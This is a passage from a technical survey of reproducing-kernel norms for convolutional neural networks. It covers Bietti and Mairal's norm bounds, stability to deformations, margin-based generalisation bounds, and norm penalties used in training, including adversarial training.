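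The lemma does not apply to ReLU, which has no power series around 0 because its slope jumps there. Zhang, Lee and Jordan use a smoothed version, the integral of a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. It equals about 0.16 at 0, where ReLU is 0, and approaches ReLU quickly on either side. Zhang, Liang and Wainwright show that this function is in the inverse polynomial kernel's RKHS and state that it is outside the Gaussian kernel's. For κ(u) = exp(u − 1), the sum in the lemma diverges once the filter's norm exceeds about 0.4.

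### From one neuron to a whole network

A neuron in the second layer applies its activation to a weighted sum of first-layer outputs. If the first-layer neurons f₁, …, fₚ lie in the RKHS of their layer, the reproducing property gives fⱼ(z) = ⟨fⱼ, φ(z)⟩, and so

w₁f₁(z) + … + wₚfₚ(z) = ⟨w₁f₁ + … + wₚfₚ, φ(z)⟩.

The combination g = w₁f₁ + … + wₚfₚ is a vector in the first layer's feature space, and the second-layer neuron uses it as a filter on the kernel's map. A filter that covers several positions has one such combination for each position. The argument also holds with pooling, because averaging the feature vectors averages their inner products with fⱼ in the same way. The lemma then applies to the second-layer neuron, and repeating the argument up to the final linear layer shows that the whole network lies in the RKHS of the full kernel.

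The recursion also bounds the norm. The lengths of the first-layer functions and the size of the second-layer weights limit the length of g, which goes into C² to bound the norm of the second-layer neuron, and so on. Bietti and Mairal obtain

‖f‖² ≤ ‖w‖² · C²(‖Wₙ‖² · C²(‖W₍ₙ₋₁₎‖² ⋯ C²(‖W₁‖²_F) ⋯ )),

where w holds the weights of the final layer. For layers after the first, ‖Wₖ‖² is the squared spectral norm of the weight matrix at each position in the patch, averaged over positions. For the first layer, the bound uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. An earlier version of the bound in the same paper multiplies by the number of channels at every layer, which makes it worse for wide networks.

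With linear kernels and σ(u) = u, C²(λ²) = λ², and the bound on ‖f‖ becomes the product of the layer norms. With any other activation, C² is a more complicated function, and the bound applies it at each layer to the result from the previous layer.

### How loose the bound is

The bound is easy to calculate when σ = κ. Then aⱼ²/bⱼ = bⱼ, so C² is κ itself, and for κ(u) = exp(u − 1) we get C²(λ²) = exp(λ² − 1). In a network with two hidden layers and a final layer, all of norm 1, the first hidden layer gives exp(0) = 1, the second gives exp(1 × 1 − 1) = 1, and the bound on the network's norm is 1.

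If both hidden layers have squared norm 4, the first gives exp(3) ≈ 20.1 and the second gives exp(4 × 20.1 − 1) ≈ 3 × 10³⁴, whereas the squared product of the two layer norms is 16.

| Squared norm of each hidden layer | Bound on ‖f‖², one layer | Two layers | Five layers | Squared product of norms, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.64 | 27,000 | 2.6 |
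| 4 | 20 | 3 × 10³⁴ | Too large to write out | 1,024 |

The bound has a sharp threshold at a layer norm of 1. If no layer norm exceeds 1, the bound stays at or below 1 at any depth. If every layer norm is 1.1 (a squared norm of 1.21), the bound is still small with two or three layers, but with six it has more than 14,000 digits.

Some of this growth reflects a real increase in the RKHS norm. In the simplest such network, with one channel, one pixel and both layer norms equal to 2, an input of length 1 that points along the first filter gives e ≈ 2.7 after the first layer and exp(2e − 1) ≈ 84 after the second. Since K(x, x) = 1 here, the RKHS norm must be at least 84 and its square at least 7,100. The squared product of the layer norms, 16, is therefore far too small to bound the squared RKHS norm, because the activation exp(u − 1) is steep for u above 1. The lower bound of 7,100 is still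 far below 3 × 10³⁴.

The Frobenius norm in the first layer adds to the problem. A layer of 64 perpendicular filters, each of length 1, has spectral norm 1 but squared Frobenius norm 64, and exp(63) is about 2 × 10²⁷. Taken one at a time, the same 64 neurons have squared norms of 1 each, or 64 in total. The larger figure comes from a step in the proof that replaces a sum of values of C² with C² of the sum, which keeps the formula short but makes the bound much looser.

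There is also a theoretical reason to expect very large norms in the worst case. Zhang, Lee and Jordan prove, under a standard hardness assumption from cryptography, that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the weights can match the best network with a ReLU-like or sigmoid-like activation. If an efficiently computable kernel gave every such network a norm polynomial in the size of its weights, a kernel method would be such an algorithm. So no efficient kernel can keep the norm small for every network with moderately large weights, though a particular trained network may have a much smaller norm than the worst one.

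Bietti and Mairal acknowledge that the actual norm may be smaller than their bound and that the bound may not explain how well trained networks generalise. For training, Bietti and colleagues use only the fact that the bound increases with each layer's spectral norm. This is a reason to penalise those norms whatever the bound's value.

Convolutional kernel networks avoid the nested formula. They approximate the feature map by projecting each layer's feature vectors onto the span of a few chosen ones, and projection cannot increase the distances between vectors. The only other weights are in the final linear layer, so that layer's norm alone limits how much the output can change, and ordinary weight decay on that layer controls stability directly.

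### Stability to shifts and deformations

Shifting an image by one pixel can change many pixel values, even though the image looks the same. The two images may then be far apart in pixel distance, so a Lipschitz bound in that distance is of little use. The convolutional kernel gives a better guarantee because its feature map changes little under small shifts and deformations.

Bietti and Mairal describe a deformation by a displacement τ(u) at each position u, so that the deformed image x_τ has the value x(u − τ(u)) at u. The largest displacement is ‖τ‖, and ‖∇τ‖ measures how fast the displacement varies from place to place. A shift of three pixels has ‖τ‖ = 3 and ‖∇τ‖ = 0, while stretching the image by 2% has ‖∇τ‖ = 0.02. If ‖∇τ‖ is at most 1/2, then

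‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ( C₁(1 + n)‖∇τ‖ + (C₂/sₙ)‖τ‖ ) ‖x‖,

where n is the number of layers and sₙ is the width of the last pooling step. In words, the representation changes at most in proportion to the amount of warping, plus a term for the displacement that shrinks as the final pooling gets wider. Multiplying the right-hand side by ‖f‖ bounds the change in the output of any function in the RKHS.

Patch extraction and pooling treat every position alike, so shifting the image before these steps has the same effect as shifting the result. The kernel mapping acts on each position separately, so it commutes with any deformation. A pure shift therefore passes unchanged through all the layers, and only the final pooling reduces its effect, which gives the term in ‖τ‖/sₙ. Other deformations give slightly different results when applied before patch extraction and pooling than when applied after. Each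 layer contributes an error proportional to ‖∇τ‖, and the final pooling contributes one more, which gives the factor 1 + n.

Patch size affects the bound through C₁, which for images grows roughly as r³, where r is the size of a patch relative to the pooling width of the layer below. Smaller patches need more layers to reach the same final pooling width, but the bound grows only linearly with depth, so small patches give a smaller bound overall. For example, a network could widen the pooling 81-fold with four layers at r = 3 or two layers at r = 9. If C₁ were exactly r³, the factor C₁(1 + n) would be 27 × 5 = 135 for the deeper network and 729 × 3 = 2,187 for the shallower one. Bietti and Mairal note that this agrees with the common practice of stacking many layers of 3-by-3 filters.

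The theorem assumes the image has already been slightly blurred, as it would be by any camera sensor. The guarantee weakens as this initial blur gets finer, because more layers are then needed to reach the same final blur width. The guarantee also depends on the kernel mapping not expanding distances.

Bietti and Mairal tested the predictions on handwritten digits, using a two-layer version of the kernel. They measured the distance from the feature vector of a reference digit to those of deformed copies, other examples of the same digit, and different digits. The distance was smallest for small deformations and largest for different digits. It grew almost linearly with the size of the deformation. Larger patches made the representation less stable in some cases, and coarser final pooling reduced the extra effect of shifts. The experiment supports the theorem about the feature map, but it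 involved no trained network, so it does not show how large ‖f‖ is in practice.

The same construction can handle other transformations. For example, if the last layer also pools over all rotations of the image, the representation becomes invariant to rotation and remains stable to small deformations.

### The gap between smoothed and real ReLU

Nearly everything above about networks in the RKHS requires a smooth activation, but ordinary convolutional networks use ReLU. Bietti and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smoothed version, keep the architecture and weights, and use the result as a stand-in for the original network. They acknowledge that the two networks' predictions may differ, and only hope that methods derived for the smoothed network will work on the original.

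Rescaling the weights of a ReLU neuron a·relu(⟨g, z⟩), as in the first section's example, leaves its function unchanged but changes the smoothed neuron that stands in for it, because smoothing affects filters with small norm more than those with large norm. The table applies the activation lemma, with the inverse polynomial kernel, to three versions of one ReLU neuron.

| Output weight a | Length of filter g | Largest gap from the ReLU neuron on patches of length 1 | Bound on squared norm |
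|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 | About 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The ReLU neuron's output is at most 1 on these patches, so the first version is useless as an approximation. Halving the gap from 0.16 to 0.08 multiplies the bound by about 100 trillion. Different scalings of the weights in the same ReLU network lead to different smoothed functions, so the RKHS norm depends on the scaling when a smoothed network replaces the ReLU network. A single ReLU neuron also has infinite norm for many other kernels, so the difficulty is not specific to this construction.

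The networks in the RKHS also differ from ordinary ones in how they rescale neurons and pool. The factor ‖z‖ that rescales each neuron is the length of a patch of the kernel's infinite-dimensional map, not of the network's finite one. This factor would cancel with an exact ReLU, but it remains with the smoothed version. The construction pools by averaging, while many convolutional networks use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. Zhang, Liang and Wainwright point out that max pooling does not fit their framework because it is nonlinear, and the recursion above also needs linear pooling.

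For real ReLU networks, Bietti and Mairal prove a separate stability bound without any RKHS:

|f(x_τ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖Wₙ‖ · ( C₁(1 + n)‖∇τ‖ + (C₂/sₙ)‖τ‖ ) ‖x‖,

where ‖Wₖ‖ is the spectral norm of layer k as a map on whole patches. The product of spectral norms takes the place of the RKHS norm. It avoids the nested exponentials, so two hidden layers of norm 2 contribute a factor of 4, and rescaling weights between layers leaves it unchanged. But it is a bound computed from weights and not a norm of the function, and it does not by itself give a guarantee of generalisation. Other researchers have proved such guarantees for ReLU networks, but theirs contain further matrix norms besides the product. The single quantity that was to govern both stability and generalisation is thus available only for the smoothed networks.

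### Residual networks, attention and later constructions

Bietti and Mairal's theory covers plain stacks of convolutional layers, like those of the VGG image classifiers. Residual networks add each block's input to its output through a skip connection. Bietti and colleagues state that their training methods adapt easily to residual networks, but that statement applies to the algorithms, not the theorem. The kernel can partly accommodate skip connections, because each layer's RKHS contains every linear function of a patch, so the sum of a neuron and a copy of one of its inputs still lies in the space. But the nested bound does not cover this case, and the pooling step would blur the copied input.

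*Why High-rank Neural Networks Generalize?* (Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues, 2025) builds a different kind of RKHS for networks with less smooth activations. Its kernel is the L² inner product of the networks produced by two settings of the weights, so the functions in the RKHS are functions of the weights, with the input held fixed. The construction covers convolutional networks with average pooling and activations such as tanh and leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope a for negative inputs. It excludes exact ReLU, where that slope is 0. The paper's constant for a leaky ReLU layer of width d grows as a to the power −d/2, so it is 10¹⁰ for a = 0.01 and d = 10, and it becomes infinite as a reaches 0. The norm of a network in this space equals its L² norm, so it can enter a bound on generalisation but does not measure smoothness.

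Attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions in a sequence, has been studied in RKHS theory mainly through other kernels. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) derives the NTK of a shallow transformer and the kernel's RKHS, and bounds the error in approximating functions of limited norm in that space. The bound does not grow with sequence length, whereas a comparable bound for recurrent networks can. The kernel's features come from gradients at random initial weights, so it describes networks whose weights are still close to their initial values.

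*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) studies a simplified form of attention. On a training set, its kernel matrix is the cube of the matrix of inner products between inputs, and the squared RKHS norm is the usual αᵀKα. But every function in this RKHS is linear in a new input x, so the space is far too small to contain an ordinary transformer. As the title states, even this simplified model does not reach the kernel regime at any practical width. In that regime, the NTK barely changes during training. Unlike Bietti and Mairal's kernel for smoothed convolutional networks, neither kernel gives a bound on the norm of a deep trained network in terms of its weights.

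## Generalisation bounds that depend on the norm

Bietti and Mairal claimed a generalisation guarantee for networks of small RKHS norm. The guarantee comes from earlier theory on kernel methods and relies on a limit to how well functions of small norm can fit pure noise.

### Fitting random signs

Give each of the n training inputs a random label εᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions is the best match to these labels that any function in the class achieves, averaged over the random draws:

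R = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

If a class can produce every labelling of the inputs with +1 and −1, its complexity is at least 1, and a good fit to the training labels is no evidence of a real pattern. When the complexity is near 0, no function in the class can fit noise, so a good fit probably reflects a real pattern.

For the functions of RKHS norm at most λ, the calculation is short. By the reproducing property, Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) is the inner product of f with the vector Σᵢ εᵢ Φ(xᵢ). The largest value this can take is λ times the length of that vector, which f reaches by pointing in the same direction. The average squared length is

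E‖Σᵢ εᵢ Φ(xᵢ)‖² = Σᵢⱼ E[εᵢεⱼ] K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ),

because εᵢεⱼ averages to zero when i and j differ and equals 1 when they coincide. An average length is at most the root of the average squared length, so

R ≤ λ · √(mean of K(xᵢ, xᵢ)) / √n.

The bound contains neither the number of weights nor the input dimension. The sum Σᵢ εᵢ Φ(xᵢ) is a random walk of n steps. If each step has length 1, the walk typically ends about √n from its start, even in infinitely many dimensions. The number of weights is absent because the argument uses f only as a vector in feature space, regardless of how a network produces it. The input dimension can still affect the bound through λ, because many smooth functions of many variables have very large RKHS norms.

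The estimate is within a factor of √2 of the true complexity of the whole ball of functions. Bietti and Mairal note that it also holds for the convolutional networks inside that ball. These networks are only some of the ball's functions, so their complexity could be smaller.

### From random signs to errors on new inputs

To get a bound on errors, replace the count of mistakes with a score that depends on the margin (label times output). It is 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at some chosen margin γ. The score has slope 1/γ, so applying it to the functions multiplies their Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. A standard theorem then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every f of norm at most λ at once,

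error on new inputs ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2λ√(mean K)/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The theorem requires λ to be fixed before seeing the data, but the norm of a trained network is known only afterwards, if at all. A union bound solves this problem. We apply the theorem to the limits λ = 2, 4, 8 and so on, allowing the k-th a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. We can then use the smallest limit that is at least the learned norm ‖f‖. This limit is less than 2‖f‖ when ‖f‖ > 2, and a finer grid brings it closer to ‖f‖.

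The bound loosens only slightly. For a norm of 1,000, the limit is 1,024, k is 10, and the allowance is δ/110. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the last term of the bound rises from 0.018 to 0.027.

### What the bound gives in numbers

The table shows the middle term, without its factor of 2, when K(x, x) = 1 and γ = 1.

| RKHS norm | n = 1,000 | n = 50,000 | Examples needed to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
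| 20 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 40,000 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 0.89 | 4 million |
| 1,000 | 32 | 4.5 | 100 million |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 4.5 gives no information. The network may still generalise well, but this argument cannot be used to prove it.

Doubling a function doubles both its norm and its margins, so only the ratio ‖f‖/γ matters. Under a kernel that does not expand distances, γ/‖f‖ is also the safe radius for an example of margin γ. The middle term is therefore 1 divided by the product of this radius and √n. With 50,000 examples, it exceeds 1 whenever the radius is below 0.0045. If even one training image with margin γ or more has an adversarial perturbation shorter than that, the bound at γ is uninformative. (A related bound covers errors under attack, which the section on adversarial robustness takes up.)

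A single pair of examples can also make the norm large. If two inputs 0.002 apart have opposite labels, a function that fits both with margin 1 has a norm of at least 1,000. A function that gets one of them wrong may have a norm of 20, and the mistake adds only 0.00002 to the first term of the bound when n = 50,000. The bound is therefore much lower for the second function, but ordinary training often continues until the network fits every example.

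For a deep network, the nested formula from the previous section gives the upper limit on ‖f‖ that the bound needs, but the results vary enormously. With five hidden layers of norm 1.1 and a final layer of norm 1, the formula limits ‖f‖ to about 164, and the middle term at n = 50,000 is 0.73. With two hidden layers of norm 2, the term is about 8 × 10¹⁴. Forcing every layer norm down to 1 keeps ‖f‖ at or below 1, but it also shrinks the margins. Such a network cannot separate two inputs a distance d apart with margins larger than d/2.

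### Products of spectral norms

For ordinary ReLU networks, the best-known bound of this kind avoids kernels altogether. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, put the following quantity, the spectral complexity, where the RKHS bound has ‖f‖:

(‖A₁‖ ⋯ ‖A_L‖) · ( Σᵢ (bᵢ/‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Here ‖Aᵢ‖ is the spectral norm of the i-th weight matrix, and bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of its rows, each row holding the weights of one neuron. The rows can instead be measured from a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as the initial weights. The first factor bounds the Lipschitz constant, and the second corrects for the size of the layers. For inputs of length 1, the bound on the error is the spectral complexity divided by γ√n, times a factor logarithmic in the width. The bound covers ReLU, max pooling and any number of classes, none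 of which fit easily into the RKHS construction.

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error, but the sum of squared weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed that growth. The normalised margins were larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, and smaller for random labels than for true ones. They were about as small for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, as for CIFAR-10 with random labels. The measure therefore ranks some tasks sensibly, but it does not distinguish a hard task from one where the network has nothing to learn that would generalise.

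A bound can track the error and still be too large to be useful. Suppose a network has five layers of 1,000 neurons each, with orthogonal weight matrices. Every spectral norm is then 1 and each bᵢ is 1,000, so the spectral complexity is 5^(3/2) × 1,000, or about 11,000. With 50,000 examples and margin 1, the bound is about 50 before the logarithmic factor. A crude bound from counting parameters is √(5,000,000 / 50,000) = 10.

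Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, found a far larger discrepancy in a real network. They trained VGG-19, a deep image classifier, to 92% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 and computed the complexity terms of several bounds for it. The spectral bound was the best of the earlier bounds, but its complexity term was about 10¹⁵, far more than the number of parameters. They left out depth and logarithmic factors, which they concede makes the comparison with parameter counting slightly unfair, but those factors are too small to account for the difference.

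Multiplying the layers' norms gives a loose bound because it allows for the worst case at every layer, where an error lies in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Arora and colleagues injected random noise, 10% as long as the signal, into VGG-19 at various layers, and its relative size fell rapidly as it passed through the later layers. They used this stability to compress the network and counted the parameters that remained. One late layer with 2.4 million weights needed 23,000 effective parameters, but an earlier layer with 590,000 weights needed 3.5 million, 70 times the number of training images. Their bound, though much better than earlier ones, is therefore still uninformative for this network. It also applies to the compressed network, not the original.

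Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the complexity of the class of all networks with a given product of spectral norms has a lower bound proportional to that product. Removing this factor from a generalisation bound therefore requires using more specific properties of the trained network. The RKHS bound of Bietti and Mairal also depends on spectral norms and may be similarly loose, but it handles convolutional structure directly and has no separate term that grows with the number of parameters.

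### Koopman-based bounds

Another way to bound an RKHS norm is to treat each layer as a linear operator on functions. The Koopman operator of a map σ turns a function h into h(σ(x)). It is linear in h even when σ is not, because composing a sum of two functions with σ gives the sum of their compositions with σ. A network is then the result of applying the layers' operators in turn to its final function g, starting from the last layer. Its norm is at most ‖g‖ times the product of the operators' norms, and this upper bound can replace λ in the Rademacher bound above.

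Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues introduced this approach in *Koopman-Based Bound for Generalization* (2023) and revised it in *Koopman-Based Generalization Bound* (2024). Their kernel depends only on x − x′ and has the Fourier transform (1 + ‖ω‖²)⁻ˢ, where s > d/2 and d is the number of dimensions. The RKHS norm is a Sobolev norm, which combines the mean squares of all derivatives up to order s when s is a whole number. The Laplace kernel with bandwidth 1 is the case s = (d + 1)/2.

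For an invertible weight matrix W, the norm of the operator is at most

max(1, ‖W‖ˢ) / √|det W|.

The numerator appears because replacing x with Wx can multiply each derivative by up to ‖W‖. The determinant appears because the same replacement squeezes the function into a region smaller by a factor of |det W|, which reduces the integral of its square. Large singular values can therefore lower part of the bound, whereas they only raise the usual norm-based bounds. The table compares three layers with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, taking s just above 50.

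| Singular values | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Koopman factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 (orthogonal) | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Fifty equal to 2, fifty equal to 1 | 2 | 15.8 | More than 3 × 10⁷ |
| One equal to 1, the rest 0.01 | 1 | 1.005 | 10⁹⁹ |

For orthogonal matrices the factor is 1 at any width, which is the main claim of Hashimoto and colleagues. They offer the bound as a complement to others. It suits layers whose singular values are nearly equal, while the Frobenius norm suits layers of low rank. Earlier experiments by other researchers found high ranks near the input and low ranks near the output, so Hashimoto and colleagues propose using the Koopman factor for the first layers and another bound for the rest. The middle row suggests that even the first layers would have to be very close to orthogonal for this to work.

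The activation must also be smooth and invertible, such as a smoothed leaky ReLU, and g must decay to zero far from the origin or match a function that does. If W maps some direction to zero, the factor is infinite, which can be fixed by multiplying the network by a function that is 1 on a large region and fades outside it. The norm of the activation's operator is hard to estimate for large s, and Hashimoto and colleagues leave a tight estimate to future work. Since s must exceed half the width, any network of realistic size needs this missing estimate.

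The experiments in the 2023 version test the bound's behaviour more than its value. In a regression problem with three inputs and a tiny network, the bound and the generalisation error fell together during training. On CIFAR-10, Hashimoto and colleagues modified AlexNet to end in a rapidly decaying function instead of softmax. At the same training error, the modified network generalised better for a range of settings. After enough training, it also mapped random noise to the region where the final function is close to zero, which fits their view of that function as a noise filter. But the modified network also differed from AlexNet in its activations and last layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the quantity in the bound.

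### The 2025 framework for high-rank weights

In their 2025 algebraic framework, Hashimoto and colleagues use the kernel on weights described in the previous section to replace the Sobolev norm with the L² norm. The resulting bound keeps the determinants in the denominator but drops the powers ‖W‖ˢ from the numerator. They claim that a network can generalise well even when its weight matrices have high rank and large singular values.

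Hashimoto and colleagues point out that large determinants also have drawbacks. With tanh, large weights push neurons into the flat parts of the curve, which increases the operator's norm. With leaky ReLU, large weights enlarge the region that the last layer has to cover, which increases the norm of the final function instead.

A more basic difficulty is that the L² norm does not control a function's value at any single point. The framework therefore bounds the network's average under a Gaussian weight centred on each input. A narrower Gaussian gives an average closer to the network's actual output but a larger constant in the bound. This constant is at least the L² norm of the Gaussian weight. For a 784-pixel MNIST image and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, that norm is more than 10¹⁷⁶. Very large determinants could offset this constant in principle, subject to the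 trade-offs above.

Hashimoto and colleagues trained a small tanh network on 1,000 synthetic examples with the bound added to the training objective as a penalty, and the generalisation error fell along with the bound. A penalty derived from the bound, which favours a large smallest singular value instead of a large determinant, also improved the test accuracy of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. These results support using such penalties in training, but they do not provide a numerical guarantee. A bound that is far too loose to explain generalisation can still yield a useful penalty.

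*On the Koopman-Based Generalization Bounds for Multi-Task Deep Learning* (2025) adapts the approach to networks with several outputs, and *Unified generalization analysis for physics informed neural networks* (2026) uses it for networks that learn to satisfy physical equations.

### Norm-based bounds of 2025 and 2026

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes bounds based on the norms of weight matrices as generally vacuous, meaning that they guarantee nothing, and notes that some cannot be computed. Both it and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) cite evidence that norm-based bounds can even be larger for networks that generalise better.

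New bounds have narrowed the gap by using more information about the weights. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use the fact that training tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank. They measure each matrix by the sum of the p-th powers of its singular values, which approaches the rank as p approaches 0. Lowering p also reduces the exponent on the product of spectral norms in the bound, and at p = 0 the product appears only in logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed then grows as width × rank × depth², compared with width² × depth² for plain parameter counting. For five layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, that is 250,000 instead of 25 million, though CIFAR-10's training set has only 50,000 examples.

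*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds for fully connected networks that depend on the trained network and the data. Their rates are exponentially tighter than those of bounds based on products of norms, but this comparison concerns scaling, and the bound for a particular network may still be too loose to be informative. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) measures the first layer's weights by their distance from initialisation, which can be much smaller than their norm, but its bounds cover only shallow networks.

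Some bounds are informative, but they mostly come from methods that use more than norms. Ledent and colleagues cite bounds for networks with compressed weights, bounds that researchers optimise directly, and PAC-Bayes bounds like those that Rouchouse and colleagues tightened by rescaling. Of those they list, the closest to an informative norm-based bound is a PAC-Bayes bound for two-layer networks, whose main term uses Frobenius norms without an extra factor for width. It is informative in several cases, but it applies to an average over randomly perturbed networks and covers only two activation functions, neither of them ReLU.

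The margin bound can't be shown to be informative for a deep network without a good upper bound on the network's RKHS norm, which is still missing. Adversarial examples give only lower bounds on the norm, which can show that the margin bound is uninformative. For very wide networks in the kernel regime, however, one can calculate the norm of the learned function from the training data.

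## Penalising the norm during training

Kernel methods can add λ‖f‖² to the training loss because they write f as a weighted sum of kernel functions. A deep network is defined by its layer weights, which do not give such a sum. Evaluating Bietti and Mairal's layered kernel is also intractable, and computing any norm of a deep ReLU network exactly is NP-hard. Bietti and colleagues therefore train with lower or upper bounds on the norm that are quick enough to compute at every step.

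A small upper bound guarantees a small norm, but the available upper bound is very loose. A lower bound can be small even when the norm is large.

### Lower bounds

The length of a vector is the largest inner product it has with any vector of length at most 1, so

‖f‖ = max { ⟨f, u⟩ : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 }.

Most of these inner products cannot be computed, but when u is a difference between two feature vectors, the reproducing property turns ⟨f, u⟩ into a difference between two outputs of the network. Maximising over only these vectors gives a lower bound on the norm, because restricting the set cannot increase the maximum.

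For the adversarial-perturbation bound, take u = Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. The feature map does not expand distances, so u has length at most 1, and

‖f‖ ≥ max { f(x + δ) − f(x) : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }.

For the gradient bound, take u = (Φ(x) − Φ(x′))/‖x − x′‖, which also has length at most 1. The maximum is then the Lipschitz constant of f, which equals the length of its largest gradient:

‖f‖ ≥ max { ‖∇f(x)‖ : x any input }.

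If the search covers all possible inputs, these two bounds are equal. The networks have no bias terms, so doubling an image doubles both its feature vector and the output, and the same slopes appear at every scale. Both bounds therefore equal the Lipschitz constant, which can be small even when the RKHS norm is large, so even a perfect search can underestimate the norm.

The deformation bound can capture some of what the other two miss. It uses u = Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x), where x_τ is a slightly shifted, rotated or warped copy of the image x. The copy may be far from x in pixel distance, but for images of bounded size and a chosen family of deformations, Bietti and Mairal's stability theorem limits the distance between the feature vectors to some r. So f(x_τ) − f(x) is at most r‖f‖. A version for small deformations takes less computation. The deformed image is roughly x + αt, where α sets the size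 of the deformation and t is the direction in which the image starts to change, so the output changes by about α⟨∇f(x), t⟩. Penalising the gradient along a few such directions is close to an older technique called tangent propagation.

### A training step with a lower bound

In practice the search covers only a mini-batch, the small set of examples used in one training step, which weakens the bound further. A classifier with K classes has one output fₖ per class, and the penalty sums their squared bounds. With the adversarial-perturbation penalty, a training step runs as follows.

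1. Draw a mini-batch of 128 images and compute the ordinary loss.
2. For each image x and class k, search for the δ that most increases fₖ(x + δ) − fₖ(x). The search takes five steps of gradient ascent and shortens δ whenever it exceeds the allowed length.
3. For each class, keep only the image and perturbation with the largest increase. Square these increases, add them up and multiply by λ.
4. Add the result to the loss and update the weights by gradient descent, holding the chosen images and perturbations fixed.

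The gradient penalty replaces the search in step 2 with the gradient of fₖ at each image, computed by back-propagation. Step 3 then squares the length of the longest gradient. If the gradients for a class have lengths 3, 5 and 20, the penalty for that class is 400, and it falls only if the function becomes flatter at the third image. For the deformation penalty, Bietti and colleagues tried 32 random deformations of each digit and kept the worst.

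These penalties do not use labels, so they can also be computed on unlabelled images. They depend only on the network's outputs, so rescaling the weights in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged does not affect them. For example, the three versions of a·relu(wx) in the first section all have a steepest slope of 1.

### Training with the upper bound

The upper bound, given by the nested formula in the section on convolutional networks, increases with the spectral norm of every layer. One way to lower it is to add λ(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²) to the loss, where ‖Wₗ‖ is the spectral norm of layer l.

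The gradient of the spectral penalty ‖W‖² is 2‖W‖uvᵀ, where v is the unit vector that W stretches most and u is the direction of Wv. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, this gradient is diagonal with entries 6 and 0, while the gradient of weight decay has entries 6 and 2. The spectral penalty thus shrinks only the direction that the layer stretches most. A training step can find u and v by multiplying a vector by W and its transpose once or twice (the power method), or by computing a full singular value decomposition, which takes more computation.

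The alternative is to impose a hard limit τ on each spectral norm. A step then has three parts.

1. Update each weight matrix by ordinary gradient descent on the loss.
2. Decompose the result as U diag(σ)Vᵀ, where σ lists the singular values.
3. Replace every singular value above the current limit with the limit, and multiply the factors back together.

Bietti and colleagues found that training with a fixed limit hardly reduced the loss. They therefore start with a looser limit and tighten it, using τₜ = τ(1 + exp(−t/κ)) at time t. If κ is two epochs (passes through the training data), the limit starts at 2τ, falls to 1.37τ after two epochs and is within 1% of τ after ten.

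Neither method reliably makes the upper bound informative. On CIFAR-10, the candidate values of τ ranged from 0.5 to 1.4, and the nested formula becomes very large in deep networks whose layer norms are even slightly above 1. The sum of squared spectral norms also changes when the weights are rescaled. For a·relu(wx), this sum equals the weight-decay penalty, although minimising it favours the balanced version.

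Training can combine a lower-bound penalty in the loss with a projection after each update. Bietti and colleagues expected the combination to control the norm more tightly than either method alone.

### Where ordinary adversarial training fits

Adversarial training also searches for harmful perturbations, but it measures the harm by the loss. It minimises the average over the training examples of

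max { ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ)) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε },

where ℓ is the loss. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), finds each δ in a few gradient steps and then trains on the perturbed example with its original label.

A perturbation of length ε lowers the margin by at most ε‖f‖, so it raises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), by at most ε‖f‖. The adversarial loss is therefore at most the ordinary loss plus ε‖f‖, and minimising it amounts to using another lower bound on the norm penalty.

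This bound is weaker than the separate penalties for two reasons. It covers only perturbations of the labelled training examples, and it reflects a change in the output only if the loss also changes. If an attack lowers a margin from 5 to 2, the hinge loss stays at 0. The logistic loss, which most classifiers use in some form, is never flat, but its slope is only 0.007 at a margin of 5, compared with 0.993 at −5. Examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently therefore contribute almost nothing.

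Bietti and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, because the regularisation weakens automatically when the classes are easy to separate. However, the network may become stable near the training examples while its RKHS norm grows, and their measurements suggest that this happens in PGD-trained networks. They also tested a related method that needs less computation than PGD. It penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which approximates adversarial training when ε is small.

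### When a worst-case perturbation equals a norm penalty

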